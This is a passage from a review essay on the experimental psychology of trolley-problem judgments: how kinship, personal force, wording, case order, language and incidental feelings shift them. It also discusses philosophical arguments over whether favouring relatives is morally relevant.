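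A small Finnish experiment comes nearer to the trolley problem. In *Differential inter-subject correlation of brain activity when kinship is a variable*, Bacha-Trams, Glerean and colleagues (2017) asked 30 people whom they would rescue from a crisis region, with options including their sister, their best friend and strangers. Of the participants, 93% clearly preferred their sister to their best friend, yet they felt almost equally close to the two, with average ratings of 9.28 for sisters and 8.80 for friends. Because so many ratings were near the top of the scale, they could have missed a real difference in attachment, but that difference would have to affect choices strongly to produce such a lopsided result.

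Students who had a romantic partner were more protective than those who had to imagine one. A partner is owed the same in both cases, so the difference probably comes from attachment to a particular person.

### Genetic and adopted sisters

Both inclusive fitness and obligation could explain a preference for a sister over an equally close friend. Comparing adopted and biological sisters can help distinguish the two explanations, because an adopted sister has the same place in the family but a genetic relatedness (r) of about 0.

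Bacha-Trams and colleagues showed 30 people a film in which one sister refuses to donate an organ to the other. Each person watched it twice in a brain scanner, on different days, once believing that the sisters were genetically related and once believing that the younger sister had been adopted at birth. Afterwards, 90% said the genetic relationship made no difference to them.

The researchers measured how closely activity in one viewer's brain rose and fell with activity in another's. When viewers believed the sisters were genetically related, their activity matched more closely in several regions that earlier research had linked to moral conflict and to thinking about other people's minds. Activity in visual areas matched more closely when they believed one sister was adopted. Eye movements, heart rate, breathing and reported emotions did not differ detectably between the two viewings.

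Bacha-Trams and colleagues conclude that merely knowing about a genetic relationship affects how people process a social situation. This conclusion is reasonable, but it is weak evidence that people would treat the two sisters differently. More closely matched brain activity shows that viewers responded more alike, not that they judged the refusal more harshly. The word "adopted" may simply have made different viewers think of different things. A separate test, which measured how quickly 30 other people linked each kind of sister with pleasant and unpleasant words, found no bias against adopted sisters. Nine favoured the genetic sister, 13 the adopted one, and eight neither.

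A direct test would give some readers a version with an adopted sister on the side track and others a version with a genetic sister. Without that test, the adoption case only slightly supports the inclusive fitness explanation.

### What people think family members owe each other

McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020), in *What We Owe to Family*, studied obligation without closeness by using stories about relatives who were practically strangers. In one story, John helps a new neighbour carry her furniture. She is either a stranger or a cousin he has not seen or spoken to in years. In another version, the stranger and the cousin are both moving in, and John helps only one. Participants then rated how good a person he was.

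In the first of five studies, 209 Americans gave ratings from 1 to 7. When only one person needed help, John got slightly more credit for helping a stranger (6.27) than for helping a cousin (6.07). When both needed help, he got less credit for choosing the stranger (4.91) than for choosing the cousin (5.35). An obligation would produce this pattern, because people earn little praise for doing what they have to do and lose credit if they neglect it for something optional. However, the extra credit for helping a stranger was small, and it was clear in the last three studies only when the researchers pooled the data.

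The fourth study also asked about people who simply failed to help. On a scale from 1 to 9, participants rated someone who ignored a relative at 4.28 and someone who ignored a stranger at 4.80. They also thought ignoring the relative was a more serious breach of obligation.

Two of the researchers later found problems with this work. McManus, Mason and Young (2021), in *Re-examining the role of family relationships in structuring perceived helping obligations*, pointed out that it is unclear what it means to "somewhat" fulfil an obligation. Participants had also rated the obligation after learning what John did, so their opinion of him could have influenced their rating. In the new experiments, participants rated the strength of the obligation from 0 to 100 before learning whether he would help.

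After these changes, participants still judged the obligation to relatives to be stronger. When two people needed help, the obligation to an estranged cousin was rated about half a standard deviation stronger than the obligation to a stranger. The obligation to a sibling was rated about a fifth of a standard deviation stronger than that to a cousin. As at the farmers' market, most of the increase came between stranger and cousin. That pattern is hard to explain by r, but easy to explain if people believe they owe more to family, however distant the relation.

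Closeness still mattered, though. The second experiment compared estranged relatives with friendly ones and asked participants what they inferred about each relationship, such as how close the two people were and how often they had helped each other. These inferences matched judgments of obligation better than judgments of relatedness did. People may think we owe more to a sibling partly because they assume siblings are close.

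Most of these stories were about small favours, so they may be weak evidence about life-and-death choices. But McManus, Mason and Young cite an earlier experiment by Baron and Miller in which people thought it worse to refuse bone marrow to a critically ill cousin than to a critically ill stranger.

### Reporting a brother to the police

In *But he's my brother*, Lee and Holyoak (2019) set family loyalty against the law. Participants imagined seeing a man who may have just committed a crime, such as punching or stabbing somebody in the street. The man was either a stranger or their brother, and a policeman was a few blocks away.

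In the first experiment, 169 participants judged a case in which the facts were unclear. When the suspect was their brother, they were less sure that he had done it, thought his behaviour less unethical and were less willing to report him.

In the second experiment, with 327 participants, the crime was certain. People now judged it just as unethical whether their brother or a stranger had committed it, but they were still less willing to report their brother. Their average willingness, on a scale from 1 to 6, was 3.44 for a brother and 4.93 for a stranger. A third experiment with 341 people confirmed the main results.

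Lee and Holyoak attribute this to a duty to protect family. Their explanation is supported by the finding that participants who felt close to their real siblings were no less willing to report the imaginary brother than participants who did not. But each of the two experiments that checked this had only about 75 people who could be included in the comparison, too few to rule out a modest effect of closeness. Participants also judged how unethical the crime was, but not whether it would be right to shield the criminal. Some may have chosen to keep quiet out of love while believing they ought to speak up.

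### When the decider's job demands impartiality

If people favour relatives because of an obligation, a competing obligation should weaken the preference. In their fifth study, McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young gave some of their 388 participants stories in which the helper had a professional duty to be fair. In one, a professor gets emails from two students who want to meet on their only day off, one of whom is her cousin's daughter. The table shows average ratings, from 1 to 7, when the helper had to choose between a stranger and a relative.

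| Setting | What participants rated | Helped the stranger | Helped the relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday life | Moral goodness | 4.56 | 5.33 |
| Everyday life | Fulfilling an obligation | 4.00 | 5.21 |
| Job demanding impartiality | Moral goodness | 4.65 | 4.30 |
| Job demanding impartiality | Fulfilling an obligation | 4.52 | 4.22 |

The preference reversed. Neither shared genes nor affection predicts this, because a professor's cousin's daughter is as closely related to the professor during office hours as at any other time. The reversal is the best evidence that people apply a rule about when family should come first.

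Navarick and Moreno doubted that the reversal would hold if somebody might die. They asked 431 students to imagine working in an emergency department after a mass shooting. Two patients have equally severe wounds, and the hospital has no guidelines for choosing between them. It can treat only one immediately, and the other will probably die. Students rated from 0 to 5 how much each patient deserved to go first and how likely they were to choose that patient.

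| Patients | How deserving | How likely to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Teenage daughter | 4.35 | 4.48 |
| Teenage stranger | 3.55 | 2.50 |
| Teenage cousin | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| Teenage stranger | 3.63 | 2.66 |

Students still favoured their family in the hospital setting. A cousin's advantage over a stranger on the choice scale was about 70% of a daughter's, although a cousin's genetic relatedness (r) is only a quarter of a daughter's.

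In a milder version, two patients needed help getting to the bathroom and had a moderate risk of falling. The students still preferred to help their cousin, but no longer rated her as significantly more deserving (4.09 against 3.91 for the stranger). Navarick and Moreno conclude that people are fairer when fairness requires less sacrifice. But participants typed their ratings into a box, and the stranger's ratings have a standard deviation of 2.77, which is impossible if every answer was between 0 and 5. One person typing 55 instead of 5 could have caused this. Without that answer, the gap would be about 0.3 instead of 0.18, so the cousin's advantage may not have disappeared.

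The professor and emergency department cases differ in perspective as well as stakes. Participants judged the professor from outside, but imagined making the hospital decision themselves about their own daughter or cousin. People may well expect a doctor to be impartial and still know they would save their own child. Navarick and Moreno suspect that people judging from outside would be less inclined to favour the decider's kin.

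### What people would do and what they think is right

This gap between choice and judgment helps distinguish attachment from obligation. If people spared relatives only because they believed they ought to, their moral judgments should shift as much as their choices. In the emergency department, a daughter's advantage was 1.98 points when students said whom they would choose, but only 0.80 when they said who deserved treatment. Tassy and colleagues found a similar gap among French students.

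Emotion seems to affect choices more than judgments. Navarick and Moreno describe an experiment in which people with psychopathic traits, weak emotional responses in particular, were more likely to say they would kill one person to save several, but no more likely to call it acceptable. If attachment works similarly, it would make people spare a relative without convincing them that they were right to.

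Still, judgments do shift somewhat, and the Chinese students tested by Hao and colleagues favoured relatives even when asked what they *should* do. Attachment alone would not explain why so many people think they ought to spare a relative.

### Which explanation fits best

The evidence is strongest against the idea that people respond to the degree of genetic relatedness (r) itself. Hamilton's rule makes the wrong prediction for cousins, and people also protect friends and partners who aren't genetic relatives. Inclusive fitness may still explain why humans become attached to their families and believe in family duties, but the trolley experiments cannot show whether it does.

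Closeness and obligation together fit the results better than either does alone. Closeness explains the results well for partners, friends and the differences among more distant relatives. It does not easily explain the preference for a sister over an equally close friend, or duties to a cousin one hasn't seen for years. Obligation can explain both, as well as the reversal when a job demands impartiality. It is fairly well established that closeness matters. It is much less certain how much of the remaining effect comes from obligation, because most of the direct evidence comes from judgments of other people doing small favours.

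The mixture may also vary from person to person. In *From Moral Psychology to Methods Morale*, McManus (2023) warns that a difference between group averages may not hold for most individuals. One person may spare a brother out of love, while another may spare a brother she dislikes because she thinks she must.

None of these experiments measured both closeness and perceived obligation in the switch case. In a better test, researchers would tell some readers that the brother on the side track is adopted and others that they haven't spoken to him for ten years, then ask each reader how close they feel to him, what they think they owe him and whether they would flip the switch.

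## Other features that shift trolley judgments

Details other than kinship also change people's answers to trolley problems. The lone target's age mattered in the farmers' market study, and psychologists have also varied how the decider kills, the wording of the question, the order of the cases and the smell of the room. Some of these effects have held up in dozens of countries, but others nearly disappeared when researchers repeated the experiments with more people.

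Psychologists often compare such effects using Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. When opinion is fairly evenly divided, a d of 0.2 means about 8 more people in every 100 say yes, and a d of 0.5 means about 20 more. At the farmers' market, the gap between a stranger and the closest relatives had a d of about 1.0, and the gap between a stranger and a cousin about 0.6.

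### Pushing a man or dropping him

Pushing a man off a footbridge differs from flipping a switch in that the decider stands next to the victim, touches him and uses muscle power to kill him. In *Pushing Moral Buttons*, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) separated these features with four versions of the footbridge case, in which a bystander called Joe can stop the trolley with the body of a workman wearing a heavy backpack.

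| What Joe does | Stands nearby | Touches the workman | Uses personal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes him by hand | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pushes him with a pole | Yes | No | Yes |
| Opens a trapdoor with a switch beside him | Yes | No | No |
| Opens a trapdoor with a distant switch | No | No | No |

"Personal force" means that the force acting on the victim comes from the decider's own muscles. Pushing the victim with a pole involves personal force, but dropping the victim through a trapdoor does not, because gravity causes the fall.

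Each participant read one version and rated how acceptable the act was on a nine-point scale. Neither distance nor touch made a detectable difference, but personal force did, with a d of 0.40 between the pole and nearby trapdoor versions. A second experiment, with 91 people, used a speedboat that had to lose a passenger to reach five drowning swimmers. On a seven-point scale, the average ratings were 2.28 for pushing the passenger out by hand, 2.33 for pushing him out with an oar and 3.3 for accelerating so that he fell off the back.

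Greene and colleagues then asked whether force matters when the death is only a side effect. In one story, Joe must run across a narrow footbridge to reach a switch and will knock a man off on the way. In another, he must deliberately push the man aside. Participants rated the deliberate push as less acceptable than the collision, even though both use muscle power and kill the man. They rated the collision about as acceptable as turning the trolley in the loop case, where one person's body stops the trolley. So force seems to matter mainly when the person using it means to do something harmful to the victim.

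Earlier researchers reported that people disapprove of the loop case more than a version in which a heavy weight behind the man stops the trolley. Greene and colleagues found no such difference. They suspect the earlier result came from careless wording, because only the loop version described the man himself as a "heavy object".

In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) repeated the main experiments in 45 countries, using an analysis plan fixed in advance. Participants in all three groups of countries rated sacrificing one person to save others as less acceptable when it required personal force. The table gives the size of the effect as Cohen's d.

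| Countries | Trolley | Speedboat |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Southern | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Western | 0.29 | 0.27 |

For these figures, Bago and colleagues excluded 81% of their 27,502 participants, mostly for already knowing such dilemmas or failing attention checks. The effect of force remained when they included everyone. The evidence that force matters more when the harm is intended was strong in Western countries and inconclusive elsewhere, where far fewer participants remained after exclusions than they had planned.

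The broader contrast between trolley cases also holds across countries. For *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected 70,000 responses to the switch, loop and footbridge cases. People in every country ranked the three in the same order, but *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* notes that they accepted sacrifice less often in Eastern countries than in Western ones.

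Comparing cases side by side can reverse part of this pattern. *Moral preference reversals* compared killing one person directly to save many with killing one person through some mechanism to save only a few. People judged the direct killing to be worse when they saw one case at a time, but better when they saw both together, presumably because the difference in lives saved was then obvious.

Few philosophers would defend personal force as a moral reason in itself. Thomson thought wobbling the handrail was just as bad as pushing. Intention has many more defenders, including everyone who accepts the doctrine of double effect, which Foot examined. But Greene and colleagues point out that the doctrine appeals to people partly because it fits our intuitions about cases, and those intuitions seem to depend on personal force as well, which is awkward for its defenders.

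### "Saving five" and "killing one"

In *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) gave half of their participants dilemmas worded in terms of killing and the other half the same dilemmas worded in terms of saving. The outcomes were identical, but the wording strongly influenced the answers. People were more willing to turn the trolley when the question described this as saving the five rather than killing the one.

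The best-known example of a wording effect is a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. A disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme will certainly save 200 of them, while the other has a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the safe programme was described as saving 200 people, 72% of participants chose it, but only 22% did when it was described as letting 400 die.

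McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. In experiments that showed each group only one wording, the wording shifted judgments by an average d of 0.50. However, the small experiments had suspiciously large effects, a sign that journals had left out experiments that failed to find an effect. A statistical correction that fills in the missing results lowered the average to 0.22, which is still clearly above zero.

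Even the corrected average provides little evidence about trolley judgments, because 207 of the 243 effects that McDonald and colleagues compared by type of story came from the disease problem or close variants of it. The original disease problem also produced a larger effect than the other stories (0.55 against 0.46).

Some philosophers and psychologists reply that the two wordings don't mean exactly the same thing. "200 people will be saved" might suggest *at least* 200, with some hope for the rest. When readers take it that way, their answers are more sensible than they look. But nobody argues that a death matters less because it is described as a failure to save.

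Judgments can also depend on who makes the decision. Nadelhoffer and Feltz found in 2008 that 65% of people thought it permissible to turn the trolley when the decider was "you", compared with 90% when he was "John". In most of the kinship experiments, participants say what they themselves would do about their own cousin, so some of their reluctance to sacrifice strangers as well as relatives may come from being the decider.

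### Which case comes first

People who consider the footbridge case first are less willing to turn the trolley in the switch case. In an experiment by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello, tabulated in Demaree-Cotton's *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (2014), 94% of participants found turning the trolley acceptable when the switch case came first, but only 78% did when it followed the footbridge case. Order made almost no difference to the footbridge case, where 46% accepted pushing the man in one order and 48% in the other.

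Order effects don't always appear. Petrinovich and O'Neill found one in a series of similar dilemmas but no major effect in two other series. The largest shift in Demaree-Cotton's table for the switch case, 36 points, comes from an experiment with only 25 people in each order, so the true effect is probably smaller.

In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported that the order of the cases affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's, even though many philosophers have taught these cases for years. The order also affected which principles the philosophers accepted afterwards. Of those who first read cases where the death was a side effect, 62% agreed that killing someone as a means is worse than killing them as a side effect, compared with 46% of those who first read cases where the death was a means.

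Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, then tested whether reflection or expertise reduced these effects in philosophers. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. The delay didn't reduce the effects of order or of "save" and "die" wording. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion or were experts on these problems.

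According to *Framing Effects*, a set of lecture notes on moral psychology, later research by Wiegmann and Horvath found that expert ethicists were still influenced by the wording of the disease problem but seemed less susceptible than laypeople to four other biases. Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer again found order effects among philosophers.

The order in which someone reads two stories cannot make an act right or wrong, but it could help them notice something. Wiegmann and Waldmann have evidence that one case draws attention to part of the causal structure of the next, so a person who has just thought about using a man's body to stop a trolley may see the workman on the side track differently. This would make the second answer better informed in some cases, but it wouldn't justify answers that still depend on the order after the person has thought about both cases.

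### Answering in a foreign language

Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) reported in *Your Morals Depend on Language* that people were more willing to push the man off the footbridge when they read the problem in a foreign language than in their own. Answers to the switch case barely changed. One explanation is that a foreign language stirs less emotion, so the thought of pushing someone is less upsetting.

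Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, combined 97 results from 9,672 people. The overall effect was small but consistent, at 0.23 on a scale almost identical to Cohen's d. It was 0.32 for "personal" dilemmas such as the footbridge, equivalent to a shift of about 13 people in every 100 if opinion is evenly divided. It was 0.11 for impersonal dilemmas such as the switch case, which could have been due to chance. These results support the original finding, but with a smaller effect.

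Whether pushing a man is acceptable shouldn't depend on the language of the question. But when people answer differently in their native language and a foreign one, it isn't clear which answer to trust. Emotion might distort the native-language answer, or a weaker grasp of what is happening to the man might distort the foreign-language one.

### Names that suggest race

In *The Motivated Use of Moral Principles*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009) asked Americans about sacrificing one man to save a hundred people. In one version, the man was called Tyrone Payton, which suggests he is Black, and the hundred were members of the New York Philharmonic. In the other, he was called Chip Ellsworth III, and the hundred were members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. Politically liberal participants were more willing to sacrifice Chip than Tyrone, but more conservative participants showed no such difference.

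When liberals read both versions in turn, the name affected their first answer, and they then gave the same answer to the second version. They evidently didn't think race was a good reason to treat the two men differently, since they avoided doing so once they could compare the versions. People who spare a cousin often show no such embarrassment. The Chinese students, for example, showed none when they answered about a stranger and a relative one after the other.

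There is much less evidence for this effect than for the effects of force or wording. Uhlmann and colleagues found it among both students and members of the public, but no project on the scale of the 45-country experiment has tested it. Their scenarios also changed the hundred people to be saved along with the victim, so the difference may partly reflect whom participants wanted to save.

### Smells, clean hands and good moods

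In the 2000s, several psychologists reported that moral judgments depend on passing feelings unrelated to the case. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) used such findings as part of their evidence that human values are too complex to specify easily for a very powerful machine. They wrote that our moral judgments are significantly affected by the smell of fresh bread, by traces of a foul-smelling spray too faint to notice, and by whether we feel clean.

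Later work has weakened this part of their evidence. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, pooled 50 studies in which researchers disgusted people with smells, tastes, pictures or other means before asking for moral judgments. Disgust made the judgments slightly harsher (d = 0.11), but the effect disappeared after correction for publication bias (d = −0.01). The uncorrected effect was strongest for smells and tastes, so bad smells may still have a small influence, but the evidence for it is weak.

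Studies of cleanliness found effects in opposite directions. Muehlhauser and Helm cite an experiment by Zhong, Strejcek and Sivanathan in which feeling clean made people judge others more harshly. Schnall, Benton and Harvey had found that it made people more lenient, with effects of 0.60 and 0.85 in two experiments with about 40 participants each. Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan (2014) repeated those two experiments using the original materials, with 208 and 126 people, and found effects of 0.01 or less in size.

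The claim about bread was weak from the start because the paper behind it, by Baron and Thomley, was about whether pleasant fragrances improve people's performance on tasks and make them more helpful. A person can become more helpful without changing their mind about right and wrong.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman mention an experiment in which the smell of a cleaning product influenced philosophers about as much as it influenced other people, but in the opposite direction. The reversal could be real or due to chance.

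Valdesolo and DeSteno reported in 2006 that people put in a good mood by a comedy clip were more willing to push the man off the footbridge than people who had watched a dull documentary. The two groups' answers to the switch case hardly differed. But only 79 people took part, and a handful of different answers would have changed the result.

Muehlhauser and Helm could support their point about context with better evidence, such as the effects of wording and order. But such effects don't show that our *values* are complicated. If a bad smell really did change our answers, the answers would be a noisy record of what we value, and an engineer should try to filter out the noise. Consistent effects, like those of kinship and intention, are harder for the engineer, who has to decide whether they belong among the values.

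### How many people change their answer?

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues that we shouldn't trust moral intuitions without independent support, because wording and order affect them. Demaree-Cotton replies that an intuition is unreliable only if it is sufficiently likely that the person would have given the opposite answer under a different wording or order. She estimates this likelihood from the difference between two groups' answers. Across the statistically significant effects in her table, about 20% of people would have changed their answer, compared with the 45% that Sinnott-Armstrong gives as an example of an unacceptable chance of error.

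We can test her method on the order effect in the switch case. Imagine putting the question to 100 people in both orders, without their remembering the first time. Suppose that *x* of them would accept turning the trolley only if the switch case came first, and *y* would accept it only if the footbridge came first. Then:

x − y = 94 − 78 = 16

Demaree-Cotton's method assumes that nobody moves in the unusual direction, so *y* is 0 and 16 people change their answer. If some people move that way, the total is higher. But only 22 people reject turning the trolley when the footbridge comes first, so *x* cannot exceed 22. Only 6 reject it when the switch comes first, so *y* cannot exceed 6. Therefore, between 16 and 28 people out of 100 change their answer.

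Even 28 is well short of 45, so this example supports Demaree-Cotton. In one respect her estimate is too pessimistic, because a person who gives opposite answers in the two orders is wrong in only one of them. If 16 people in 100 change their answer and each order is equally common, order accounts for about 8 wrong answers in every 100. The other 84 people answer consistently, but they may still be wrong.

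The average also hides a large difference between people. When the footbridge comes first, 22 people say that turning the trolley is unacceptable, and at least 16 of them would have accepted it if the switch had come first. So if someone sees the footbridge first and gives that answer, the chance that it depends on the order is at least 73%. Demaree-Cotton recognizes that the risk varies, but uses the average because people rarely know which influences they are under, although someone who has just read about the footbridge does know.

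McDonald and colleagues object that a difference between two groups cannot show how likely any particular person is to change their judgment, because some people might be influenced every time and others never. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, therefore gave the same people both versions of several problems and concluded that the results strengthen the case against some moral judgments.

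McDonald and colleagues also believe that their meta-analysis shows intuitions to be less reliable than Demaree-Cotton suggests, but the two sides' estimates are close. When opinion is evenly divided, a d of 0.50 corresponds to about 20 people in 100, which matches her average, and the corrected figure of 0.22 corresponds to only about 9. They disagree mainly about how much error is acceptable. McDonald and colleagues think this depends on the stakes, and that a rate we could tolerate in a classroom may be too high for a decision about medical treatment.

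Several influences could also add up. If three independent influences each had a 20% chance of changing an answer, all three would leave it unchanged only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Demaree-Cotton accepts that this is possible but notes that nobody had tested how such influences combine. She also excluded questions about what people would choose or do, because she doesn't consider the answers moral judgments. This removed the original disease problem, where the gap was 50 points.

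Joshua May (2018) generalizes this reply in *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind*. To discredit moral judgments, a critic must find an influence on them that is both large and morally irrelevant. May argues that the clearly irrelevant influences, such as smells, tend to be small, while the large ones, such as intention, may well be relevant. Order and wording fit this pattern less well, since they are clearly irrelevant but sometimes change the judgments of 15 or 20 people in 100.

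Kinship is an even harder case for anyone who defends these judgments by arguing that the effects are small. At least 43% of people at the farmers' market would have changed their answer if a close relative had replaced the stranger, close to Sinnott-Armstrong's 45%. The shift was much smaller when French students judged what was acceptable, but nearly as large when Chinese students said what they should do. With shifts that large, a defender of these judgments needs to show that kinship is a good reason for them.

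### The effects side by side

| Feature | Size of effect | State of replication | Defended as a moral reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close relative instead of a stranger | 43 points at the farmers' market (d about 1.0) | Similar results in several countries | Yes, by philosophers who accept partiality |
| Personal force | d = 0.40 in Greene and colleagues' footbridge cases; 0.27 to 0.59 in Bago and colleagues | Strong, in 45 countries | Rarely, though intention often is |
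| Touch or nearness alone | None detected | Touch tested in two of Greene and colleagues' experiments, nearness in one | Rarely |
| "Save" or "kill" wording | d = 0.50, or 0.22 after correction | Strong for the disease problem, less tested for trolleys | No, though some say the wordings differ in meaning |
| "You" or "John" as the decider | 25 points | Found again, but reversed among philosophers | Yes, Demaree-Cotton thinks it may be relevant |
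| Order of cases | 16 points for the switch, about none for the footbridge | Found repeatedly, including among philosophers | No, though one case may shed light on another |
| Foreign language | 0.32 for personal dilemmas, no clear effect for impersonal ones | Holds up, but small | No |
| Names that suggest race | Found among liberals only | Little independent evidence | No |
| Disgust from an unrelated source | d = 0.11, or −0.01 after correction | Much weakened | No, though some defend disgust at the act itself |
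| Feeling clean | 0.60 and 0.85 at first, then about 0 | Failed in larger experiments | No |
| Good mood | More willing to push, in 79 people | Uncertain | No |

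## Whether kinship is morally irrelevant

Kinship shifts trolley judgments more than most features psychologists have tested, and philosophers disagree about whether it should. Some trace the preference for relatives to natural selection and conclude that it is not evidence about right and wrong. Others defend partiality, which means giving more weight to the interests of people one has a special relationship with. On their view, a mother has a real reason to save her daughter that a passer-by lacks.

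### An argument from evolution

In the eighteenth century, David Hume observed that, other things being equal, people love their children most, then their nephews, then their cousins, then strangers. He thought that our sense of duty follows the same order. Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, points out that Hume could not explain this order. Evolutionary theory can, because genes that led animals to favour close relatives were more likely to spread. Singer adds that this explanation does not justify our duties to kin.

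Singer mainly criticizes the different judgments people make about the switch and the footbridge. For most of human history, people could kill each other only at close range, so we recoil from pushing a man but not from pulling a lever. Singer thinks it doesn't matter morally whether a way of killing existed a million years ago or appeared in the last two hundred years, and he sees no point in looking for a principle that justifies both reactions.

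Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the general form of such reasoning. One premise states what caused a belief, and another states that this cause has no connection with the truth. Applied to a relative on the side track, the argument runs:

1. People judge that they should spare a relative because natural selection favoured ancestors who protected their kin.
2. Natural selection would have favoured this whether or not kinship matters morally.
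3. A judgment that comes from such a process is no evidence of its own truth.
4. So the judgment that one should spare a relative is no evidence that kinship matters.

Kahane compares this with deciding what to believe by flipping a coin. He also supports premise 2 by quoting Darwin, who wrote that if humans had evolved to live like hive bees, unmarried females would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers".

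Premise 1 is harder to establish than it looks. Every belief has causes, and most of them give no reason to doubt it. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that doesn't cast doubt on relativity. In Kahane's account, a cause discredits a belief only if it prevents the belief from being based on good reasons. A woman might first want to spare her sister because of an evolved impulse, and go on believing that she should because of everything the two of them have done for each other. A critic would have to show that these later reasons are only a product of the impulse.

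The argument can still hold even though Hamilton's rule fits people's answers poorly. Kahane points out that it needs only some evolutionary story of that kind to be true, not any particular one. If the preference for relatives had spread by chance, its origin would have even less to do with morality.

Premise 2 assumes that some moral truths do not depend on what people care about, a view called objectivism. If values instead depend on our deepest attitudes, natural selection could not have led those attitudes away from the truth, because there would be no truth independent of them. Kahane observes that the philosopher Bernard Williams, one of the most influential defenders of partiality, rejected objectivism and so would have no reason to be troubled by debunking arguments.

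Even if every premise is true, the argument removes only one source of support for favouring relatives. It does not show that favouring them is wrong or that kinship is morally irrelevant.

### Assuming that kinship is irrelevant

A bolder argument does aim to discredit the judgments themselves. Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, considers it the best case that Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene make against intuitions like the one about the footbridge. Adapted to kinship, it has four steps:

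1. Judgments about whom to sacrifice respond to whether the lone target is a relative.
2. Whether the lone target is a relative is morally irrelevant.
3. So these judgments respond to something morally irrelevant.
4. So they carry no weight.

Turan (2022), in *Does autonomous moral reasoning favor consequentialism?*, supplies the reasoning between 3 and 4. A judgment has authority only if it reliably tracks moral facts, and judgments that respond to irrelevant features do not reliably track them.

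Berker objects that brain scans and evolutionary history contribute nothing to this argument. It would be just as convincing without them, because its force comes from premise 2, which no experiment can establish. Berker accepts that no reasonable philosopher thinks it matters in itself whether one kills with bare hands or from a distance. But many reasonable philosophers think it matters whether the person on the track is one's daughter, and against them the argument assumes the point in dispute.

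Berker also doubted that anyone had correctly identified what people respond to in footbridge cases, and suspected that the real factor might not look morally irrelevant once found. The same doubt applies to judgments about relatives. Premise 2 is plausible if people respond to shared genes, but much less so if they respond to thirty years of mutual care or to a duty that siblings owe each other. The experiments suggest that people respond more to closeness and obligation than to the coefficient of relatedness (r), which makes premise 2 harder to defend.

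Partialists can also use this argument against impartial judgments. Berker imagines critics of impartial ethics replying that impartial judgments are the faulty ones, because they fail to respond to something that matters. The two sides are then back to arguing about what matters.

### How much the science can add

Greene answered in *Notes on "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" by Selim Berker* (2010), which he circulated as work in progress. He agrees that no moral conclusion follows from scientific findings alone, but argues that findings can still help support one. Suppose researchers discover that a defendant's race affects how juries decide death-penalty cases. Combined with the moral premise that race ought to be irrelevant, which doesn't come from science, this finding implies that some juries decide unfairly. Nobody could have reached that conclusion without the research.

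This is a good reply to the claim that science is idle, but it doesn't help much with kinship. The jury example relies on a moral premise that nearly everyone accepts, that race should not affect verdicts. The corresponding premise, that kinship should not affect trolley judgments, is the one that partialists reject.

Greene wanted science to challenge people's values as well as show where people fail to live up to them. In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2015, first published 2014), he argues that moral psychology favours certain forms of consequentialism, theories on which the right act is the one with the best results. Lott's *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?* (2016) reconstructs Greene's two routes to moral conclusions and rejects both.

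The "direct route" uses a case of incest. Joe and Jane are siblings who grew up apart, meet as adults, fall in love and make sure that they cannot have children with genetic diseases. Greene argues that if our urge to condemn them comes from an emotion that evolved to prevent birth defects, if birth defects aren't at issue, and if we have no additional reason to condemn them, then we shouldn't. A parallel argument about the switch would be:

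1. The urge to spare a relative comes from an emotion that evolved because it spread genes.
2. Spreading genes is not what matters at the switch.
3. We have no additional reason to spare the relative.
4. So we should not spare the relative on account of kinship.

Lott objects that the evolutionary story makes no difference to the incest argument. If we can find a good reason to condemn the couple, the origin of our disgust doesn't undermine it, and if we can't, we should stop condemning them whatever that origin is. Greene replies that the clause about additional reasons only rules out other ways to defend the condemnation. With kinship, however, the whole dispute is about that clause (premise 3), since partialists offer several additional reasons.

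Lott goes a little too far in treating the science as irrelevant, because experiments can test the reasons people give. A man might say he would spare his cousin because of the summers they spent together. If he would also spare a cousin he had never met, those summers don't explain his judgment, and he has to find another reason or reconsider. The finding that people feel obliged to cousins they haven't seen for years poses a similar problem for anyone who defends family loyalty purely by appealing to shared history.

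Greene's "indirect route" concerns when to trust quick emotional reactions in general. He compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. Automatic reactions work well only where trial and error has shaped them, through our own experience or that of our biological and cultural ancestors. We should therefore rely more on conscious reasoning for unfamiliar problems, where good instincts would be what he calls a "cognitive miracle". Lott reports that Greene offers two signs that a problem is unfamiliar: it arises from recent cultural developments, or people disagree about it while agreeing on the non-moral facts.

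The two signs conflict when applied to relatives. Trolley cases are recent, but people have always had to choose between their own family and others in danger. Yet people who agree on all the facts still disagree about what to do. It is also unclear what this long experience has taught us, since trial and error may have made our instincts good at keeping our own children alive without making them fair to other people's children.

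### Whether impartial judgments survive

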